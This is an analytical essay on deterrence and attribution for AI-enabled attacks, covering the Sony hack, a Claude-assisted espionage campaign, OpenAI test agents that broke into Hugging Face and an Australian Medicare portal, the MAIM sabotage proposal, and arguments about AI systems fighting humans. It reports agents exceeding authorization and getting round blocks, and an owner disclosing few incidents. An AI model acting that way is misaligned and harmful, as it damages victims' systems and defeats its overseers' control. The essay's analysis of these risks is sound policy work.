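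On November 24, 2014, hackers crippled the computers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI announced 25 days later that North Korea was responsible. Some independent security researchers doubted the FBI's conclusion but could not check it, because the government kept part of its evidence secret. *The New York Times* later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain the FBI's confidence and the government's secrecy.

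The punishment was mild. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals. In 2018, prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer whom they had little prospect of arresting. They accused him and his co-conspirators of also stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and releasing WannaCry, malicious software that struck computers in about 150 countries in 2017.

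So identifying and punishing the attacker did not stop the attacks. With $q$ at 0.9, a threat works if the loss is more than a ninth of the gain, but a few more sanctions on a country already under heavy sanctions may not have caused even that much loss. A much harsher response would have risked a war over an attack on a film studio. North Korea's internet connection also failed for several hours that December, but Washington never publicly took responsibility. If that was retaliation, keeping it secret prevented it from deterring anyone else.

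### Attacks that the AI's maker traced

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had detected an espionage campaign in mid-September and investigated it for about ten days. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly thirty organizations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement, and outsiders had little evidence they could use to check Anthropic's claim. The immediate penalty for the attackers was losing their Claude accounts.

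People directed that campaign, but nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13, 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from end to end. Although Hugging Face had used its own AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, it still did not know which model had powered the attacker, or whether that model ran on a company's servers or was one that anyone could download.

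OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models were the source. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and they had searched for the answers to the test. The two companies came close to missing the connection, according to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether it was affected, apparently without suspecting its own models. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help canceling some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in a separate investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same.

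The delay was much longer in Australia. On June 18, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the delay, drawing on documents that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

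Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. He complained about the late notice and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

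| Attack | Who named the source | Time until the public knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | FBI and Justice Department | Almost 7 years | The suspect died before any charge |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | FBI | 25 days | Sanctions, then charges against one man |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | About 2 months after detection | Closed accounts |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8 days after the attack ended | Investigations and lawsuits |
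| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | 14 weeks | An apology and government reviews |

The short delay in identifying Hugging Face's attacker is misleading, because it depended on OpenAI, the owner of the attacking agents, looking for the source and then admitting it. Most independent checks also depended on OpenAI. It asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the attack, but only the events of July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If the attacker had been a hostile group running a downloaded model, Hugging Face would have had its own logs but no records from the attacker to compare them with.

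### Punishing an owner for what its agent did

OpenAI's report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." This is a new problem for deterrence, which assumes that the party being threatened decides whether to attack. OpenAI did not choose to attack Hugging Face, so a threat of retaliation against OpenAI could only have affected how carefully the company tested its models.

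American states have investigated and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Stan (2026) reported on August 4 that fifteen state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records (*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether weak controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A lawsuit in September argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", a claim the company called meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued in November. Its attorney general called the attack "completely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a faulty environment without proper supervision (ABC Color, 2026, *California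 demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos*). Hugging Face itself chose not to sue.

Suppose that precautions costing $4 million a year would cut an owner's chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. If the victim always identifies the owner, the precautions pay for themselves when the penalty is above $50 million. If the victim identifies the owner only one time in five, the penalty must exceed $250 million. A large enough threat will make owners careful, but no penalty would remove the remaining 2% risk. With fifty careful owners, the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is about 64%. That might be tolerable if the incident were a theft of test answers, but not if it involved a weapon that destroys half of what the victim owns.

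Severe penalties also give owners a reason to keep quiet. If the victim has a 20% chance of finding out unaided, an owner who cares only about the expected penalty will confess only if the penalty for confessing is less than a fifth of the penalty for being caught. But an owner who plans to confess then faces only the smaller penalty, which weakens its reason to take care. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had made only 27 public. Independent inspection would help by raising the chance of discovery. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would support.

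Pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior. After the Medicare scandal, it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and Kwon said that it now monitored models in real time during tests. But an agent still got in, even though OpenAI was more careful. Forty-eight hours is also too long to wait for such notice when leaders fear that missiles could land within ten minutes.

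A threat could be aimed at the agent instead. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model after the attack and restricted access to it, but this deters other agents only if they expect the same treatment and mind it, and nothing in the record suggests that they do. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese describes the agent finding a way around blocks that were in effect telling it "no". A company can train its next model to behave differently, but that changes the model's tendencies without any threat.

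If the owner is a state, its victim also has to work out whether the attack was ordered or accidental, and an attacker has good reason to claim it was an accident. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a state's agents attack a rival by accident and a 1% chance that the state orders an attack disguised as an accident. An attack is then only 33% likely to be deliberate, and a victim that requires 60% confidence does nothing. If better precautions cut the chance of an accident to 0.5%, an attack is 67% likely to be deliberate and the victim retaliates. Careless owners therefore make it easier for malicious ones to avoid retaliation, as a frequent attacker does for other attackers in the formal model of imperfect attribution. A bystander hoping to provoke a war could also exploit the confusion by running another country's model.

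### Small groups with very destructive weapons

Every attacker described so far except Ivins had something that its victims could threaten, such as a government's assets or a company's revenue. A small group with an engineered pathogen might have nothing comparable. If it stays anonymous, $q$ is close to zero, and even if someone finds it, $L$ cannot exceed the little it owns. Lowther (2013), in *Thinking about Deterrence*, a US Air Force volume, accepts that some adversaries, particularly some non-state ones, may not be deterrable. Groups that do not mind dying are even harder to deter.

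Some groups depend on people who do have something to lose. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined the fear that a state might secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of about three quarters of terrorist attacks that killed at least 100 people, and of 36 out of 37 attacks that killed at least ten on the soil of the United States or a major ally. Since few states sponsor terrorism and most sponsored groups have only one sponsor, they argued that identifying the group would soon lead investigators to the state. But these were conventional attacks, which groups often claim with pride. An outbreak might not look like an attack at first, and the anthrax letters remained unsolved for years.

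Threats against sponsors of attacks have a mixed record. Before 2001, American officials warned Afghanistan's Taliban government that they would hold it responsible for attacks by al-Qaeda, which it sheltered. The Taliban kept sheltering the group, perhaps because the United States had answered al-Qaeda's 1998 embassy bombings with only a round of cruise missiles. After September 11, identifying the attackers took days and the Taliban lost power within about two months, too late to deter the attacks. Libya gave way, but only after years of United Nations sanctions. The United States and Britain charged two Libyans in 1991 with the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and Libya handed them over in 1999.

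An AI company can be in a position somewhat like a sponsor's, because a group that rents its model depends on the company and leaves records with it. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign through such records. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids this kind of detection.

AI might also make conspirators harder to catch by reducing the number of people a plot needs. If each member has a 2% chance of talking or making a fatal mistake, a plot of thirty people has about a 45% chance of exposure, while a plot of three has about 6%. Replacing 27 people with AI agents makes exposure less likely, unless someone is watching the agents.

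Denial still works against anonymous groups and AI agents because it doesn't depend on identifying attackers or making them fear punishment. In the foreword to Lowther's volume, Major General William Chambers calls for combining the threat of costs with the denial of benefits. Protecting everyone against an offense-dominant weapon is by definition expensive, but it may be much cheaper to control the materials, equipment or AI systems that a group needs to build one.

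Denial and detection reinforce each other when a group needs several attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of getting the group caught, and that the group otherwise tries again. It then has a 25% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If better controls cut the chance of success to 2% per attempt, that figure falls to about 6%. Without any chance of capture, a patient group would eventually succeed in either case. Even at 6% each, the chance that at least one of ten such groups succeeds is almost even.

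## The proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Denying an opponent the means to build a weapon can work between governments as well as against small groups. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed doing this to AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The three argue that if one state tries to dominate the others by building it first, rivals will sabotage the project, and that a government that expects this won't try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

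Rivals would have reason to act whether or not the builder kept control of its AI. Losing control would put everyone's survival at risk, while keeping it might give the builder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others.

### Stopping a sudden gain

A group could use AI to gain dominance without destroying anything. Suppose that A and B each hold 50% of influence and B's project would raise its share to 95%. A has no attack to retaliate against, and once B has succeeded, A's weapons may no longer work against it. Retaliation is useless here, as it is against a group that builds a Dyson swarm before anyone else. Sabotage could stop B before it succeeds. If it works, B stays close to 50% and loses only its investment, and A doesn't have to ruin half of B's economy to keep the shares even.

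Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder that begins with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. After each step, the rival has a chance to back down and the saboteur can see whether it needs to go further. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the last step is a different kind of threat, because it relies on punishment rather than on denying the rival its AI project.

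Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and would avoid hardening them. They would also develop inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves consumers.

The arrangement would protect some states' shares of influence better than others'. A state that can't compete in AI but has skilled hackers, such as Russia, could still block a rival's bid. Countries with neither competitive AI nor skilled hackers would be protected only if someone else did the sabotage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that locking in the current balance of power is a drawback of MAIM, because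 it would give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic.

### A threat that has to come first

The chance that a rival sabotages a project in time depends on different factors than the retaliation probability $q$ does. The rival must notice the project while it can still be stopped, be able to reach it, and be willing to act. If the chances of these are 70%, 80% and 50%, the chance of sabotage is 28%.

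Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation reliable and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the rest.

| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A nuclear attack | Research that advances by degrees |
| Visible in time | Usually, through satellites and radar | Doubtful if work is hidden or spread out |
| Attacker known | Usually | Doubtful, since AI could imitate another country's hackers |
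| Ability to respond survives | Yes, with secure forces | Unclear |
| Response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain, because owners can rebuild |
| Weapon stays under control | Mostly | AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject this test in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics. They write that MAIM is preemption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can prove who did it. This removes two rows, because a saboteur that moves first doesn't need a force that can survive an attack, and it knows whose data center it is hitting. The rows on triggers, visibility and success still apply. They matter more for a preventive threat than for a retaliatory one, because a country that fears a rival's research has to act on a forecast rather than on an attack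 it has already suffered.

Because MAIM relies on prevention, it needs each side's most valuable AI projects to be easy to destroy, whereas nuclear deterrence is steadier when each side's weapons are hard to destroy. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that this inverts the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, and that MAIM would make first strikes official policy. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

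### Seeing a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that governments would see a bid in time. Chips, computing power and data centers are the obvious things to count, but better algorithms may matter as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report in time. The work is spread over many places, including at least a dozen American laboratories. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the technology.

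Governments could therefore miss a real bid or sabotage a harmless project. The second error may be more common than it seems. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be correct. To make nine out of ten alarms correct, they would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 190 such years. The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of rivals. If five states each had an independent 5% yearly chance of attacking by mistake, at least one would do so in about 23% of years.

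Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They would reduce it with inspections, some carried out by AI, and with technology that verifies where chips are. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a race without MAIM would be calm, but it doesn't fully answer Arnold, because a false alarm is much more dangerous when a government has promised to act on it.

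Abecassis thinks the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states won't rush to accept verification without a strong reason and that deterrence would supply one. The circularity may be less of a problem than Abecassis suggests, since large data centers give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide. Rivals could start by watching the buildings from outside and then bargain for inspections. But watching buildings reveals little about the algorithms used inside, and the surprise in DeepSeek's case was its algorithms.

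The United States and China also can't monitor each other equally well. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens freely. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts. If his assessment is right, MAIM would restrain the United States more than China, and an American government might not want to preserve it.

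### Where the line would be

A threat works best if both sides know which act would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that this act be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. They distinguish this from present research, in which AI assists people.

Automation increases gradually, which makes it hard to draw a line. Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw one if the United States advanced in small steps, and Abecassis expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. Limits on computing power would lower these figures, but a state could plausibly keep people doing the last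 5%, deny that it had begun a recursion, and still leave its rivals far behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that NATO never would. Early, mild sabotage can also show a rival where the line is.

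The reply is right that deterrence doesn't require an exact line, and vagueness even removes the safe spot at 95% automation. But an AI company may not know that its next model will alarm a foreign government, whereas a pilot knows when he is entering foreign airspace. Abecassis notes that developers can't reliably predict what their models will be able to do, and that a finished model can become much more capable when people give it better tools. Mild sabotage is also a poor warning if its victim mistakes it for a software fault.

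In September 2026 the United States and China took a step that might help. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced the same agreement but called the technology AI. The channel covers accidents and attacks but does not limit research. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026) quotes an investor who asks whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. A Brookings Institution scholar told the paper that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

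A channel could still prevent one kind of mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese data center, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take the intrusion for the first step of a sabotage campaign. An American official could call to say that the government hadn't ordered it, but would need evidence, such as the company's records, because a government that had ordered it would say the same thing.

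The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would show each side a little of how the other judges danger. Afterward he said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments keep it, it doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI.

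### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Sabotaging a nuclear power's most valuable technology might start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so be deterred from carrying out the sabotage they had threatened.

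How much risk A would accept depends on how sure it is about B's project. For example, A's share of influence might fall from 50% to 5% if B succeeds, and to zero in a nuclear war.

| Chance that B's project would bring dominance | Chance that sabotage stops it | Highest risk of nuclear war A would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | About 5% |

Weak evidence about a rival therefore causes false alarms and also makes the saboteur less willing to act, which B can exploit by keeping A uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States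 did over Cuba in 1962, if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly.

The RAND commentary doubted that the threat was feasible at all. Mazarr says that, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading projects depend on a few enormous data centers that are hard to put underground, and on supply chains for advanced chips that a powerful state could block for months or years. These claims are compatible, because crippling a country's whole AI industry would take many strikes, but stopping its most advanced project might take only a few, as long as that project stays concentrated in a few data centers.

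The intermediate steps of escalation could also disappear. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as a last resort, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

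Hendrycks and Khoja answer fears about escalation much as they answer fears about visibility, by arguing that the race causes the danger and MAIM gives the race some order. They say that seeking total dominance could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defense. Norms can change quickly, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country has nuclear weapons. The record since 1945 also partly supports their argument, because limited attacks on nuclear-armed states have so far drawn conventional responses, even when Ukraine hit Russia's bombers.

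Their reply still assumes that governments would come close to war even without MAIM. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. In that case, teaching governments to see a rival's data centers as a mortal threat could create the danger MAIM is supposed to manage. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what leaders would believe without MAIM, and those beliefs may change before they have to decide.

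### How much a delay is worth

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Abecassis notes that developers who find a training run damaged can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have affected. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, a 100-day training run would take 112 days. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has watched, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace. He had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development.

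Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only has to hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states have a better system of verification. Keeping shares constant requires less in one respect, because it depends on the gap between rivals and not on when superintelligence arrives. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If both were moving at the same speed, delaying only the United States by six months would have closed that gap. If both sides suffer equal delays, as in the exercises, the gap stays the same.

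Late sabotage achieves much less. Suppose B starts level with A and does research ten times as fast as A for six months before A stops it. B has then made five years of ordinary progress, while A has made six months of it. If B is halted for another six months, it is still four years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so there may be time to respond. But A has to act near the beginning, when it has the least evidence.

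### Whether the prize is worth the risk

The RAND commentary raised a more basic difficulty. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project rivals destroy, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose B loses 2 points of its share by racing and gains 45 if it succeeds. B will race if it has more than a 4.4% chance of getting past the sabotage. Adding a punishment of 20 points whenever the bid fails raises that threshold to 34%, but the punishment has to come from the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest. Abecassis also concludes that delay alone is too weak a deterrent against a prize this large, and that making the threat strong enough pushes MAIM toward punishment.

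Hendrycks and Khoja don't think any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a firm response. If one did, they argue, MAIM would still be useful. Rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, and that state would have to spend resources protecting its project. If it ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

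This answers the objection better if the goal is to preserve shares of influence than if it is to preserve peace. Sufficiently reliable sabotage could protect the shares even if the threat deterred nobody, because a failed bid leaves them nearly unchanged. But A would then have to carry out its threat repeatedly. If each round of sabotage had a 3% chance of leading to war, ten rounds would have a 26% chance. The phrase "sober next steps" also doesn't specify what A should do when sabotage has failed and only war remains.

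Delaney estimated the odds of each step in the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of MAIM. They are one analyst's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. At 80% for each step it would be 51%, and at 50% it would be about 13%. The 25% is also not the chance of lasting stability, because Delaney treats as a separate question whether some country would later attempt a secret breakout.

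### Harden the data centers or leave them exposed

The critics at RAND would protect AI projects instead of keeping them vulnerable. Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and stay roughly level in capability. Each would disperse and harden its data centers and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The hotline of September 2026 fits this plan at least as well as it fits MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter an adversary's new weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it.

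The disagreement is mostly about how suddenly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. In that case, hardened data centers calm both sides, because neither fears a sudden attack on its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a hardened data center would let a rival finish its bid for dominance undisturbed, and building one would look like preparation for that bid.

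Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, stopping advanced AI development before it starts by limiting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Both are easier to monitor than research, and rivals would have more time to respond to a violation. But everyone would go without some of AI's benefits for longer, including states that never sought dominance.

Delaney notes that someone who favors MAIM should not want AI projects to have the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see in and interfere. But a project that Chinese or American spies can enter may also be open to other thieves, which would make it harder to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to do. A copied model in the hands of a small anonymous group is much harder to find and sabotage than a data center.

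## Arguments about adversaries that retaliation would barely hurt

The threat of sabotage or retaliation deters only an adversary that minds the damage. A government would mind losing a data center or a city, but an AI system fighting on its own behalf might not, and neither might some human rulers. Nobody has observed such an adversary. In the crisis simulations, present models played governments, so the results are weak evidence of what an AI would risk for its own ends. The arguments about these adversaries therefore rest on largely untested assumptions.

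Most of these arguments concern $L$, the loss that retaliation would cause. If $L$ is a tenth of $G$, the gain from an unanswered attack, retaliation must be 91% likely to deter the attack. If $L$ is zero, no threat of retaliation can deter it.

### Restoring an AI from copies

A commenter under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI can make a country much less sensitive to retaliation. Owners can spread AI infrastructure widely and, after a war, use backups or surviving copies to restart any system that an attack shut down. An AI could therefore accept losing 99% of its own side as long as the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild and take over the rest of the universe unopposed.

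The argument works when influence is measured as a share of the total. Suppose A and B hold 50 units each, B destroys all of A's, and A's retaliation destroys 99% of B's. B then has only 0.5 units, but A has none, so B's share has doubled from 50% to 100%. This would be true even if B had known that A would retaliate.

The result requires A to lose everything, though. If A keeps a single unit, B's half unit is only a third of the total, and B's share has fallen by 17 points. Other groups must also own almost nothing. Suppose A and B hold 49.5 units each and bystanders hold 1. If the same war spares the bystanders, B's share falls from 49.5% to 33%. Against this adversary, A may gain more from hiding a small reserve or having an ally elsewhere than from planning a larger strike.

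The other premise is that 1% is enough to rebuild from. A backup is useless without a computer to run it on, and computers need electricity and spare parts. If a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years, and B would have to restart chip production by then with a hundredth of its former industry. If it couldn't, its real loss would be 100%, and it would lose its entire share of influence instead of none of it.

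A restorable AI is therefore indifferent to most retaliation, but it can still fear extinction. If B holds half of everything and would hold all of it if it survived a war, it attacks only if its chance of being wiped out is below 50%. Few governments would accept a risk anywhere near that high.

The essay's author replied to the commenter that parties differ in how large a lead they need before they will strike. Those that rebuild easily, tolerate risk or care mainly about the future need only a small one. A state that cares about its civilians needs to be able to win with almost no losses. If a war ends in either outright victory or ruin, and a democracy values its present situation at 100, victory at 105 and ruin at 0, the democracy needs a 95% chance of victory before it will strike, whereas the AI needs only 50%.

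This difference comes from what each party values. An AI that cared about the copies now running, and not only about what their successors might achieve, would have as much to lose as the democracy. We can't infer whether an AI cares about its running copies from its ability to make them.

### Hostages on only one side

Carlsmith suggests that good values may be uniquely vulnerable because they require protecting "frail biological humans". In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) writes that biological weapons may have no effect on AI systems, and nuclear weapons may be no more dangerous to them than other weapons. If any AI system can join the fighting, there may be no AI civilians for humans to hold hostage to protect their own. Some data centers are also in human cities, so attacking them would kill the people the attack was meant to protect.

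Goldstein mainly worries that such a war would be hard to limit. Schelling thought that enemies limit wars by noticing conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the difference between gas and explosives, which each expects the other to respect. These lines work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side then prefers to fight a limited war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

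Now suppose the AI has no civilians and loses nothing extra when humans also go all out, so going all out is worth 0.3 to it whether or not humans do the same. It would then hold back only if it were at least 75% sure that humans would too. A limited war is still the best outcome for both sides, but it is harder to reach.

Christiano counters that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, and humans could threaten that infrastructure. An AI can't run without electricity, which people lived without for thousands of years. At present, people also operate the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that released a plague would kill the people who maintain it. It would first need robots that could take over their work. Even then, it would need large buildings, which are hard to hide and easier to hit than a population spread across a continent.

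The AI's vulnerability thus depends on when the conflict happens. If robots do replace the maintenance crews, retaliation would harm the AI less, which lowers $L$. Humans may also become less willing to retaliate, because a second plague could kill those who survived the first. That would lower $w$, the chance that the victim chooses to strike back.

Goldstein proposes giving AI systems something comparable to lose. Governments could publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could stop at a border. Having land would also make AI systems easier to threaten.

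### Rulers who no longer need their people

Human rulers could come to resemble the restorable AI. In the same thread, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*'s author argues that automation creates a perverse incentive. Once rulers no longer need civilians for their labor, they can gain by putting them at risk, as long as the rulers and other key decision-makers are safe themselves. The author worries less that leaders will try to win a nuclear war than that they will bargain more recklessly, and imagines an accidental war over a larger share of the Moon's surface.

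Suppose a ruler would gain 10 from a confrontation and counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, 900 of it from losing the population and what it produces. The ruler would accept a risk of war of up to about 1%. If the ruler counted only the other 100 as a loss, the limit would be about 9%. Over ten confrontations at the limit, the chance of at least one war is about 10% in the first case and about 61% in the second.

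It is unclear how much of rulers' caution comes from needing workers. In 1957, when China depended on human labor about as heavily as any country, Mao Zedong told a gathering of communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. He was more careful in 1964, when China tested its first nuclear bomb and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

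A ruler who didn't care about the population would still want to keep factories, data centers, power and their own life. Rivals could threaten the automated industry or the ruler's bunkers, but leaders who expect an attack on themselves have more reason to delegate or automate launch authority. So $L$ shrinks but doesn't disappear, and what remains is harder to threaten safely.

The same ruler's threats of retaliation are also more believable, because the ruler has less to fear from a further exchange of attacks. A group that still cares about its people is therefore easier to deter than its rival and worse at deterring it. If the rival uses this advantage to extract concessions, the caring group's share of influence declines even without an attack.

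### Parties that accept the end of the world

Some adversaries might not care whether anything survives. Carlsmith's locust-like agents are a milder case, because they want to keep growing and retaliation that destroyed their resources would prevent this. He imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and he thinks nobody could coordinate with them to end an arms race, because they love weapons. Threats can still work on them where appeals to a common interest fail. Their advantage is that they don't regard resources spent on weapons as wasted.

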